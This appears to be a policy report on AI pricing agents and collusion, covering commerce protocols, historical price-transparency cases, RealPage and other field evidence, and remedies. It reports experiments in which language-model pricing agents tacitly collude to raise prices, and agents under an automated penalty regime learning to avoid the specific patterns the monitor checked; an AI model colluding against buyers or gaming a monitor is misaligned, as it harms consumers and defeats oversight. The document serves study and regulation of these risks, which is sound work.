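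Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. It covers the purchase from searching a shop's catalogue to tracking the order. Each shop lists the functions it supports in a file at a standard web address (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*). An agent reads the file and includes a link to its own profile with every request. Without a common standard, fifty AI services and fifty shops would need 2,500 separate connections. In April, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the Tech Council that steers the protocol, which left ten of its sixteen possible seats filled.

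Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces a signed record that the user authorised a payment, but it does not publish prices. Shops can use it within a UCP checkout.

The Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta had been preparing with Shopify and Walmart, came out in October. Its other backers are Stripe and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The protocol lets each company decide how much an agent may do. In an example on the protocol's website, a hotel lets any agent search for rooms but requires the user to sign in before the agent can see reservations. Stripe and Shopify also take part in a rival protocol run by Visa, according to *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

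PPC Land reports that a scan of more than three million websites in May found UCP on only 26. That count may be out of date, because Shopify now documents a standard address where agents can search a store's catalogue through UCP.

### What a feed contains and who can read it

A shop that wants its products to appear in ChatGPT can send OpenAI a product feed, a file with one row for each item it sells. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* requires each row to include the price, stock status, brand, seller, title, description, image, web address, a stable identifier and the countries involved. Optional fields include a sale price, the shipping charge, the return period and the product's barcode number. The schema has no fields for the shop's costs, its sales or the lowest price it would accept.

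OpenAI's product feed has become slower to update. In the 2025 holiday season, OpenAI accepted updates every 15 minutes, according to Forrester's *A Holiday Season Gift-Wrapped In Agentic Commerce*. OpenAI's later guide, *Agentic Commerce*, recommended one full file a day with updates in between. OpenAI's *Overview* now recommends a full file at least once a day, and Productsup's *OpenAI Product Feed* reports that OpenAI has suspended the channel for faster updates to main feeds until at least late 2026. Shops can still change prices during the day in the feeds that supply OpenAI's advertising.

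Rival shops cannot read the feed itself, but each row links to a public product page where they can see the price. To submit a feed, a shop has to verify its identity and then upload the file to OpenAI or give OpenAI an address to fetch it from. The product page may also be more up to date than the feed. OpenAI's *Submit product feeds* explains that the shop's live site or plugin still checks the current offer when a customer acts.

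The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) gives rivals a more direct way to check each other's prices. Its designers describe "permissionless onboarding", which means any agent with a public profile can query any participating shop without registering first. The documentation also lists "another business" among the possible users. A rival's pricing agent could therefore request prices in the same way as a shopping agent.

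A rival that looks up a shop's price might not see the price a customer gets. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Catalog Capability*, a listed price reflects the shop's terms for that request, may apply only to that session and is not binding until checkout. Discounts can also lower the price later. In a Google demonstration that Rijo describes, a flower shop lists a bouquet at $35, and a 10% discount code lowers the total to $31.50. A rival that looked up the bouquet without the code would see $35.

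| | OpenAI's product feed | UCP catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| How prices travel | The shop sends OpenAI a file | The agent asks the shop |
| How current they are | Updated at least daily | Current when the agent asks |
| Whether rivals can read them | Only through public pages or ChatGPT | Yes, unless the shop restricts access |
| Where private discounts can appear | At checkout | In the quoted price or at checkout |

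### How long a price cut stays hidden

As noted earlier, the two sellers can sustain a price of 20 only if δᵏ is at least 0.5, where k is the number of days before a rival notices a price cut. Until then, the cheating seller earns about 1,000 a day, so cheating is worth

1,000 × (1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ).

With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, keeping the price at 20 is worth 5,000.

| Days until the rival notices | 0.9ᵏ | Value of cheating | Does the high price last? |
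|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2,710 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.53 | 4,686 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.48 | 5,217 | No |
| 14 | 0.23 | 7,712 | No |

Switching from weekly to daily price data would make this cartel possible. Updating the data every 15 minutes instead would not change the result, because a one-day lag already makes cheating unprofitable. Larger groups can tolerate less delay. With n sellers, δᵏ has to be at least 1 − 1/n, so at the same discount factor five sellers could tolerate a lag of two days and ten sellers only one.

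A discount factor of 0.9 a day is very low if it reflects only interest. At an interest rate of 5% a year, two sellers could tolerate a lag of about 14 years. A factor of 0.9 makes sense when the market may soon end, for instance because there is a 10% chance each day that the product sells out for good. Such a market lasts ten days on average. If the average were 90 days, the sellers could tolerate a lag of about two months. Faster feeds should therefore help collusion most in markets for short-lived goods, such as event tickets, seasonal clothes and hotel rooms for a particular night.

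Speed also makes it cheaper for sellers to reach a high price. Suppose both charge 15 and earn 250 a day each. If one raises its price to 20, it sells nothing until the other follows. It loses 250 if the other takes a day to follow, but less than 3 if the other takes 15 minutes. Once both charge 20, each earns an extra 250 a day. A seller with fast data can also withdraw the increase quickly if nobody follows, so it risks little by trying.

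### Airline fares, concrete and groceries

US airlines had something like a shared product feed by about 1990. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which the airlines owned, collected their fares and sent them at least once a day to all the carriers and to travel agents' booking systems. A fare could carry a first ticket date, before which nobody could buy it. An airline could list an increase that would start in two weeks, watch whether its rivals listed the same one, and postpone or withdraw it if they didn't, without losing customers in the meantime.

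In December 1992 the US Department of Justice sued the company and eight airlines. It alleged that they had used these dates, and codes attached to the fares, to negotiate fare increases and to link a cut on one route to a rival's cut on another. The department estimated that travellers had overpaid by as much as $1.9 billion. The airlines settled by 1994 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop announcing most fare increases in advance. The economist Amalia Miller later found that fares fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement. The ban on advance notices may therefore have done less to lower fares than the threat of prosecution, at least in a market where airlines could still see one another's current fares.

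Denmark's competition authority created a similar problem by trying to help buyers. In 1993 it began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Average prices of those grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard found that neither a building boom nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. Concrete firms had been giving customers confidential discounts. After publication began, rivals could see these discounts, which made it harder for a firm to undercut the others secretly.

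Making prices public lowered them in Israeli supermarkets. From May 2015, large food chains had to post each shop's prices online in files that software could read. Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi compared the affected prices with several control groups and found a fall of 4% to 5%. Newspapers used the data to compare chains, and discount chains quoted the comparisons in their advertising. Customers probably learned more from the files than competitors did, because a chain could already send someone to check a rival's shelf prices, while few customers would visit five shops to compare the price of a whole basket.

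Both effects appeared among Chilean petrol stations. Fernando Luco found that their margins rose 9% on average after the government put pump prices online. The increase was smallest where drivers searched for prices most, and margins fell in some of those places.

### Why protocols could push prices either way

Online shops are more like the supermarkets than the concrete firms, because rivals' software already tracks their list prices. A protocol that makes those prices easy for shopping agents to read therefore mostly gives new information to buyers. That should encourage competition, as long as the agents compare offers and the sellers haven't already settled on a high price.

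Rivals could still learn something new from standard fields. A shop can disguise a price cut as free delivery or a longer return period, and a rival's software may miss it. If the barcode number, shipping charge and return period are in separate fields, the software can match identical products and calculate what a buyer really pays. Sellers that want to avoid undercutting one another then have fewer hidden price cuts to worry about.

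Private offers make it harder for sellers to coordinate. If most agent purchases include a discount that only the buyer sees, rivals learn little from the list price, much as in the concrete market before 1993. Even then, a seller that loses a regular customer may suspect that a rival offered a discount, as Stigler pointed out. It could also look for the discount by posing as a customer. Agents are supposed to identify themselves under UCP, but a rival can create a new profile or use an ordinary shopping agent. A shop could better protect a secret discount by offering it only to customers who have signed in, which the Personal Agent Protocol makes easier. New customers would then miss the best prices, at least on their first order.

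AP2 might weaken this secrecy by accident. A buyer who says "the other shop offered me $550" may be bluffing, so sellers have reason to doubt it. If a signed purchase record included the price, the buyer's agent could show it to another shop when asking for a price match. The buyer might save money, but the second shop would also have proof that its rival had given a discount.

Shops could not easily use the airlines' signalling method in OpenAI's feed. OpenAI asks for the current price, and sale dates in the file do not schedule a price change, so a shop has to send a new price when a sale starts or ends. UCP is more flexible because any company can add an extension under its own web domain, and a group of shops could use one to publish next month's prices. Shops could also write "rises to $599 on Monday" in an ordinary product description. That notice may help customers, who can buy before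 Monday, but it also invites rivals to match the increase, as airlines' first ticket dates once did.

### Open standards are not the same as open prices

The Autorité de la concurrence recommends that companies develop and maintain commerce standards through transparent, open and collaborative processes, so that no dominant operator has excessive control. It also wants the standards to be as open as security and reliability allow, with open-source software and full interoperability. Large companies have the resources to help write the standards, while later entrants have to comply with rules they didn't help write.

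These recommendations address the power of the companies that supply agents, which is a separate problem from coordination among sellers. A standard can be free for anyone to use and still carry quotes that only one buyer can read, so authorities could follow the French advice without requiring shops to publish what each customer paid. They would need to be more careful about requiring every shop to admit every agent, because rivals could use their own agents to see a shop's prices.

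Open governance brings a smaller risk, because it lets rivals decide together which price fields exist and who can query them. Amazon, Etsy, Target and Wayfair compete for many of the same customers, and all four have seats on the council that steers UCP. Rivals often have to work together to write technical standards, and nothing suggests that these companies have discussed prices. Still, the council should publish its reasons for adding any field that reveals discounts or future prices.

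### The choices that would matter most

Slowing the feeds down would be a poor remedy because shopping agents would work from stale prices, while rivals could still read the product pages. In the example with two sellers, the delay would also have to reach a week to break the cartel.

Keeping discounts private would do more to prevent collusion, because sellers could then secretly undercut a cartel. Protocols could leave list prices open to everyone and return the final price only to the buyer who requested it. Shops should not have to share completed sale prices with rivals, even as delayed or averaged figures, if rivals could easily work out individual discounts from them. But private prices also make it easier for shops to charge some customers more, so buyers' agents would still need to collect quotes from several shops.

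Protocols could also require sellers to let customers buy at any published price as soon as it appears. A seller that wanted to propose an increase would then have to charge the higher price and risk losing sales. In the example in which both sellers charge 15, a seller that charged 20 alone for a day would lose 250, whereas announcing a price of 20 for next month would cost it nothing. Exceptions would be necessary where buyers need notice, as with annual contracts, but allowing announcements of future prices that sellers commit to would cover most of these cases. The airlines' notices were useful as signals partly because an airline could withdraw them.

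The company that runs a shopping agent can still see private quotes. Under ACP, ChatGPT receives the total after discounts from each shop where it starts a checkout. If such a company also sold pricing agents to those shops, it could use one shop's secret discounts to set another's prices, and the secrecy would no longer protect buyers. Contracts between shops and agent suppliers should therefore bar the use of checkout data in pricing tools for competing sellers, and auditors should be able to check that the shopping and pricing systems are separate.

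## What prices in real markets show so far

Researchers studying a real market see only what sellers charged, so they have to estimate what the same sellers would have charged without pricing software. In a simulation, they can calculate the competitive price because they wrote the demand formula. Economists have tried to make such estimates from real prices for German petrol stations, online marketplace sellers and American landlords. The pricing programs they studied mostly predate language models.

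### Petrol stations that changed their habits in 2017

German petrol stations have to report every price change in real time to a public authority. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these reports to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so they looked for signs of its use in the price data.

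In their December 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues tracked three measures of each station's pricing from 2016 to 2018: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. If two of the three breaks came within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, report in their 2023 summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, that the version accepted for publication used four measures, including responses to oil prices and the weather, and counted about 20% of stations as adopters.

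Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. For instance, a new manager might install it and also raise margins for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that a decision at headquarters doesn't depend on one station's local circumstances.

In the draft, adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. Where two stations competed and only one adopted, margins did not change either. Where both adopted, margins rose by 38% and prices by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

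The often-quoted 28% rise in margins comes from an earlier working paper by Assad and the same co-authors. Clark and Ershov put the rise at almost 40% in markets with two or three stations, while MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, gives 30%. The size of the rise is therefore less certain than the pattern. In every version, margins rose only where all the local stations had adopted pricing algorithms.

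Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Software that was just better at predicting demand should have raised margins straight away, so the delay suggests the programs were learning. Stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This is clearer retaliation than Fish and colleagues saw from their language-model agents. However, the draft's data end in December 2018, so a pair that adopted in mid-2017 would have had only about six months of higher margins in the sample. The researchers also couldn't tell whether rival stations had bought the same program, so it's unclear whether a shared supplier mattered.

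### Price wars and resets among online sellers

On Amazon, shops that sell the same product share one page, and most orders go to the offer that Amazon features, which is usually among the cheapest. Many sellers use repricing tools that undercut the cheapest rival, down to a minimum the seller sets. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) found that sellers who started using these tools cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by almost 10%.

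The companies that make the tools then added a feature meant to end the price war. When the price gets too low, the tool raises it sharply and waits for rivals to raise theirs.

In the earlier example, two sellers have buyers who will pay up to 20. If each seller uses a tool that charges 10 cents less than its rival, with a minimum of 14, they undercut each other from 20 down to 14 and stay there. If one tool is set to jump back to 20 at that point, the other moves to 19.90 and the slide starts again. This raises the average price from 14 to about 17 without either tool having to learn anything.

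In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, this resetting eventually raised prices by 11.4%. If the software had first lowered prices in such a market by the average of 9.67%, the increase would cancel that discount and leave prices less than 1% above where they started (0.9033 × 1.114 ≈ 1.006). This is only a rough guide, because the two averages come from different sets of products.

Musolff also modelled how sellers choose among the available tools, and in that model the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. But price cycles were fairly rare in the data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. A language-model agent could make them more common, because it could notice from the price history that its rivals use a simple rule and will raise their prices if it raises its own.

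Software can also lower prices in markets where sellers pay to be shown prominently. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies programs that both set prices and bid for advertising. If these programs learn to bid less against each other, sellers' costs fall and some of the saving can reach buyers. The data fit this account, with lower prices where heavy algorithm use coincided with searching that took shoppers a lot of effort. But the platform could recover some of the lost advertising revenue by raising its commission.

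### How RealPage's software priced apartments

RealPage is the largest supplier of software that recommends rents to American landlords. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), its products AI Revenue Management and YieldStar used confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage trained models on these records to predict whether a prospective tenant would apply and whether a current one would renew. The software then recommended a rent for each floor plan. A third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied on data that landlords entered themselves.

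The department alleged that some of the software's features pushed rents up. The software used competitors' data to calculate a price floor and ceiling for each property, and it could recommend a rent above the ceiling but not one below the floor. It was also easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. A landlord could have the software accept recommendations automatically, but to reject them had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan, according to the complaint as summarised in the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024).

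A 2022 ProPublica investigation drew public attention to landlords' use of RealPage's software to set rents. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the suit in January 2025. It claimed that landlords had unlawfully agreed with RealPage to share confidential data and to use software that aligned their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

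The Justice Department based its claims about agreements on each landlord's arrangement with RealPage, so it didn't have to show that landlords had agreed with each other on a particular rent. That argument would be harder to make against two shops that separately subscribe to a general-purpose model, because neither has agreed to pool its sales data with the other.

### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected landlords' software choices by hand and matched them with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. They wanted to distinguish two possible effects of the software: helping landlords react faster to the market, and setting rents that maximise its users' joint profit. Both would raise rents in a boom, but in a recession faster reactions should lower rents while coordination should keep them up.

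From 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software charged less than similar buildings nearby and had fewer empty apartments. From 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The software therefore made rents more responsive, which sometimes benefited tenants.

There were also signs of coordination. Users charged higher rents and filled fewer apartments where more of the neighbourhood used the same program. Neighbours' use of the other main program made no significant difference. Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated how readily renters in ten cities would switch between buildings, then tested which kind of landlord behaviour best explained the rents. The rents fitted joint profit maximisation among users of the same program better than independent pricing, both for RealPage's customers and for LRO's before RealPage bought LRO in 2017. The result for the merged company was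 inconclusive.

The RealPage evidence is some of the best field evidence that a shared pricing tool can matter, but RealPage's customers shared data as well as software, so it doesn't show what a shared model would do alone. It also doesn't show how the coordination arose. Calder-Wang and Kim say they do not detect an "act" of coordination.

Researchers estimate that joint pricing added $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million apartments in 2019. That comes to about $1.3 billion a year, though they report a total of $1.5 billion. President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and a total of $3.8 billion for 2023. It assumed that the software's users coordinated, without testing for it, and used averages for whole metropolitan areas. Both estimates are differences between two modelled prices, not rent increases observed when landlords started using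 the software.

A PYMNTS article drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol offers a reason why the $25 is small. A nearly full building has few apartments for tenants leaving a more expensive building nearby, so landlords take few tenants from each other and have less to gain by coordinating.

Pooled data could also change rents without collusion, because a competing landlord with a better forecast of demand will set a different price. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a test to distinguish this effect from collusion. They work out the range of rents that competing landlords could charge, however information is distributed among them. Rents outside that range would point to collusion.

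### What RealPage agreed to change

The department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. The main terms are as follows.

| Practice | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No confidential data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Local patterns | Existing models may distinguish states but nothing smaller; new ones may not distinguish places within the country |
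| Price limits | Rents may go as far below the floor as above the ceiling, and each landlord sets the limit |
| Accepting recommendations | No incentives to accept, and no obstacles to rejecting |
| Surveys and meetings | No new surveys of competitors' confidential data, and no discussion of pricing strategies |

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend that period by 18 months. The settlement lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

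A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). North Carolina's own case was still continuing then, WSOC-TV reported. The landlord Greystar had already settled with several states for $7 million, and LivCor settled with nine for the same amount in June (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). Because RealPage settled, the department never had to prove at trial that the software had raised rents.

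### Language models that set real prices

Evidence on language models is much thinner. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* said in January 2026 that their deployments were too recent to have produced public data at scale. In March, the CMA could cite only a few field studies of algorithmic collusion, naming those by Assad and Musolff, which both concern older software. It also said it was screening markets for such collusion.

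Most known deployments are unsuited to testing whether AI agents collude. In Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small real shop, but a lone shop has no rival agent to coordinate with, and neither does a single vending machine like those Andon Labs runs. Project Deal involved many agents, but they were selling one-off belongings.

Delta has said that it uses generative AI to help set some domestic fares. The public dispute that followed was about whether Delta would charge each passenger a personal price, which it denied. Whether airlines' pricing systems avoid undercutting each other is a separate question. To study it, researchers would need to know which routes Delta's system priced and what its rivals used to set fares on those routes.

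Alibaba's Xianyu may be the most informative case, because one company recommends prices to many sellers. But people there often sell a single used item and leave, so they have little reason to fear retaliation for undercutting others. Xianyu could still raise prices, as Cao and Hu's model suggests, by recommending the same high price to sellers of similar phones.

### Why ordinary price data could miss collusion

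While few sellers use agents, even a large effect from collusion would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in costs and demand. Suppose each market has two rivals, and collusion raises margins by 38% but only where both use agents. If 20% of sellers adopt agents at random, both rivals will use them in 4% of markets, and the average margin will rise by 1.5%. If only 2% adopt, both rivals will use them in one market in 2,500, and the average margin will rise by about 0.015%.

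Researchers would also struggle to identify markets where language-model agents set prices. A shop that already reprices every hour could replace its old program with an agent without changing the pricing patterns that revealed which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software. The agent's instructions are also private, and a few words in them can change prices substantially.

Even if researchers know which sellers adopted the software, they may have no unaffected market to compare them with. If landlords who use the software raise rents by $70, and nearby landlords who don't use it respond by raising theirs by $20, comparing the two groups would show an effect of only $50. And if a supplier updates a model that sellers everywhere use, the update affects the comparison group on the same day.

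Laboratory experiments usually give every seller an agent, whereas real managers may decline to use one or may override it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* warns that ignoring this choice may lead researchers to overestimate the risk of collusion.

### The records researchers would need

The most useful record would be a dated log of which model, version and instructions produced each price. Sellers or their suppliers could keep one. Researchers would have to combine it with unit costs, sales and the prices customers paid, including private quotes. Without cost data, they could mistake a price increase that only covers higher delivery costs for a higher margin. They could also miss the discounts that keep a market competitive if they didn't see private quotes.

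They would also need some sellers to get agents for reasons unrelated to local conditions. A marketplace could arrange this by introducing its pricing agent at random, provided it randomised whole markets and not individual sellers. It would give the agent to no sellers in some markets, one seller in others, and all sellers in the rest. The German results suggest that an experiment giving the agent to only one seller in each market could miss the harm.

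The marketplace could test whether high prices depend on retaliation by funding a coupon that cuts one randomly chosen seller's price for a few days. Sellers that aren't colluding might also respond to the coupon, so the test would need to compare markets with many agents to other markets. If retaliation keeps prices high in the agent markets, rivals there should be more likely to cut their prices sharply and then return to the old high price once the coupon expires.

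Researchers can run a rougher test in rental housing without a new experiment. After RealPage stops using competitors' confidential data, they can compare how rents change in neighbourhoods where many landlords used its software and in those where few did. The comparison won't be clean, because some landlords had already changed their practices under earlier settlements. But if the pooled data were holding rents up, the rent gap between the two kinds of neighbourhood should narrow as leases come up for renewal.

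## Whether market rules and enforcement can keep prices competitive

The US Justice Department could sue RealPage because landlords had signed contracts with the company and sent it confidential records. Two seller agents that reach a high price only by watching each other's listings leave no such evidence. To keep their prices competitive, regulators would need a law that applies even without an agreement, or the market would have to be designed to reward price cuts.

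### What competition law can reach

The US, the EU and the UK can all act against price-fixing agreements and hub-and-spoke collusion, even when software carries them out. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about Lithuanian travel agencies that shared a booking system, Eturas, whose operator had messaged them about capping online discounts at 3%. The court held that judges could presume an agency had joined in if it knew of the message, unless it had distanced itself from the cap, for example by objecting. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, says a business may break the law if it could reasonably expect the pricing advice it receives to draw on a rival's confidential data, even if nobody told it so. The company that gives the advice can be liable too.

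Competition law mostly doesn't prohibit purely tacit coordination, because firms may watch their rivals and adapt. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can go beyond the Sherman Act with its power over "unfair methods of competition", which it has used against an Amazon program called Project Nessie. Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, reports the FTC's allegation that Nessie predicted when rival shops' software would follow a price rise, raised Amazon's prices then and brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit. A judge let the claim proceed in September 2024. But Schwartz argues that even this power in effect requires anticompetitive intent, which would be hard to show if a firm had told its agent only to maximise profit.

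The UK's market investigations help to fill this gap because they can address features of a market that harm competition without finding that any firm broke the law. They can lead to orders that change how the market works, but not to fines for past conduct. In 2014 the CMA's predecessor found that British cement producers were coordinating tacitly. It ordered the largest producer to sell a plant and barred producers from sending customers general letters announcing price rises. A similar order could stop shops from publishing future prices through a commerce protocol. The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects the CMA may use this power on markets with AI agents if voluntary engagement with the industry falls short.

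Two US states passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. One of them, California's Assembly Bill 325, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. It bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or while coercing someone else to adopt its recommendations. It also makes antitrust suits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. If two shops set prices with the same foundation model and it uses rivals' prices, the model might meet the definition, but sharing it would remain lawful without a conspiracy or coercion.

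New York's law covers only rented homes. It bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses several landlords' data, and it applies to companies that supply such software. Neither state's law covers separate agents that learn to stop undercutting each other by observing public prices.

### A duty to avoid gullible software

Schwartz is more worried about simple pricing programs than about clever ones. With a few clicks, an online seller can have a marketplace's pricing tool copy a competitor's price. Schwartz calls such programs "gullible" because they match a price increase without checking whether a lower price would earn more.

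In the two-seller example, suppose one seller's program instantly matches the other's price. If the other charges p, each sells 50 units and earns 50 × (p − 10), which is highest when p is 20. Undercutting wins no customers, so D equals C in the earlier condition and the required discount factor falls to zero. Even a seller that cared only about today's profit would charge the monopoly price.

Schwartz proposes a duty of care, similar to the liability others have proposed for software that is too easy to hack. Using or supplying a program that reacts to competitors but cannot respond to deadweight loss, meaning the worthwhile sales that a high price prevents, would breach the duty. It would probably need new legislation. Because the duty would apply to software suppliers as well as sellers, the FTC could pursue a few large marketplaces instead of thousands of small shops.

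One objection is that smarter software is harder to build, so the duty would push small sellers towards a few outside suppliers and make their pricing more alike. Schwartz replies that many sellers already use their marketplace's tools, and that the standard is low enough for most suppliers to meet. This reply is weaker for language models, because an agent that reads its own sales and tries different prices would probably meet the standard, yet such agents reached high prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment. A shop could comply by replacing a price-matching rule with the same agent its rival uses. Schwartz leaves open how the law should handle programs sophisticated enough to collude by themselves.

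### What enforcers are doing now

The CMA is using tools that include machine learning and AI agents to screen markets for algorithmic collusion. Its leniency policy, which can let firms that confess escape or reduce penalties, now also covers exchanges of sensitive information through a shared algorithm. The CMA also offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and advises firms to test how their pricing agents respond to different prompts.

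Leniency and rewards work only if somebody knows about the collusion. When agents learn on their own to avoid price wars, there may be no insider to confess. The agents' written plans could partly replace an insider's testimony, but only if firms keep those plans and somebody reads them.

On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the UK's financial, data protection and communications regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four will work together as more people use them. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms launching such agents (DRCF, 2026). Meta released Muse in the UK eight days later, and the CMA (2026) responded with a statement on consumer protection, which requires clear information and fair terms. These rules deal more with whether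 a shopping agent serves its user than with whether rival sellers' agents keep prices high.

### Automatic penalties in a simulated market

A market operator could also write rules for the agents and enforce them during trading. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in the market where two firms choose how much of two goods to make. They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a ban on collusion in each agent's prompt, and a public list of rules with automatic penalties.

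Under the enforced rules, a simple program checked each round for signs such as high concentration or firms specialising in one good. A first violation brought a warning. Later violations brought fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. After that, the firm was suspended from the market. Firms that returned to normal behaviour could earn credits that reduced their fines. Every agent's prompt included a notice of its current status.

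| | No rules | Written ban only | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs rated severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs rated strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban hardly helped, and GPT-5 Mini's ratings got worse with it. The penalties worked for all six combinations of models, but the threat alone was rarely enough. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs.

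Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that penalties deter collusion if

p × S ≥ gain from colluding,

where p is the chance of detection and S is the cost of the penalty. In the earlier version of this market with unequal costs, full collusion raised each firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800 per round, a gain of 356. A fine of 35% costs 630, so it deters collusion if the chance of detection is at least 57%. A fine of 100% needs only 20%.

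Ordinary cartel fines look weak by this test. The UK's maximum is 10% of annual turnover. Each colluding firm in this market takes in 4,200 per round, so a firm that sells nothing else could be fined at most 420 for each round in a year. Fines alone would deter one-year cartels only if the CMA caught about 85% of them, and would not deter two-year cartels even if it caught them all. Colluding firms also risk damages claims from customers and penalties for individual managers, but an agent that has learned to collude tacitly may face none of these.

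The fall in severe cases is limited evidence of success, because the program penalised firms for the same concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to rate collusion. The agents learned to avoid those patterns, but buyers may not have paid less. Profits fell by 16%, partly because of the fines. The rules could also punish the most efficient outcome described earlier, in which each firm makes only the good that costs it less to produce. Each good would then have a single seller, which exceeds the concentration limit for relief from fines.

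### Penalties that agents notice only in their profits

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* measures prices directly and tests three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in Fish and colleagues' two-seller market. The first was a prompt warning that the market was monitored. The second deducted expected damages from each firm's profit each period, based on the chance of detection and the firm's accumulated overcharge. The third added a seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. The table shows the results with the profit prompt.

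| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Share of the way to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 57% |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 24% |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.47 | 8% |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.38 | Below competitive |

Nobody told the agents how the damages worked, and their plans gave no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. They saw only that high prices earned less than before. By the end, the deductions averaged less than 5% of profit, so small penalties can be enough when they arrive immediately. Real fines usually come years later, too late for an agent to connect them to its prices. Calculating the damages also required knowing the competitive price, which an authority would have to estimate.

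These results come from one model and seven runs per condition, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The warning had a larger effect here than the written ban had in *Institutional AI*, while an anti-collusion instruction in Keppo and colleagues' tests pushed most prices almost to cost. The effects of such prompts vary too much for an authority to rely on them.

### Showing the cheapest seller first

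A marketplace can reward price cuts, without fining anyone, by showing cheaper sellers to more customers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, using both theory and simulations with Q-learning programs.

Suppose the 100 buyers in the two-seller example buy from whichever seller the marketplace shows them. If the marketplace always shows the cheaper seller, the competitive price is 10. Patient sellers can still collude at 20, because a seller that undercuts to win all the buyers can lose them all when its rival retaliates.

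The marketplace can weaken retaliation by remembering who cut its price. Say that a seller that wins the top place this way keeps it until a rival is cheaper by more than m. A seller that undercuts the cartel earns about 1,000 at first. It can then charge 10 + m and keep every buyer, because a rival would have to sell below cost to displace it. It earns 100m in each later period instead of nothing, and the condition for colluding becomes

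δ ≥ 500 / (1,000 − 100m).

The threshold is 0.625 when m is 2 and reaches 1 when m is 5, where a seller can secure 500 per period after cheating. That equals its share of the cartel's profit, so no amount of patience keeps the cartel together. The price settles around 15 because the advantage also protects the winner from competition. With five sellers, an m of 2 is enough to break up the cartel, and the price is about 12.

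Johnson and colleagues found that such rules can work in theory even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In their simulations, large gains for consumers could require rules that considered past behaviour and treated sellers unequally. A marketplace using those rules would have to explain to a seller why a rival charging the same price kept the top place.

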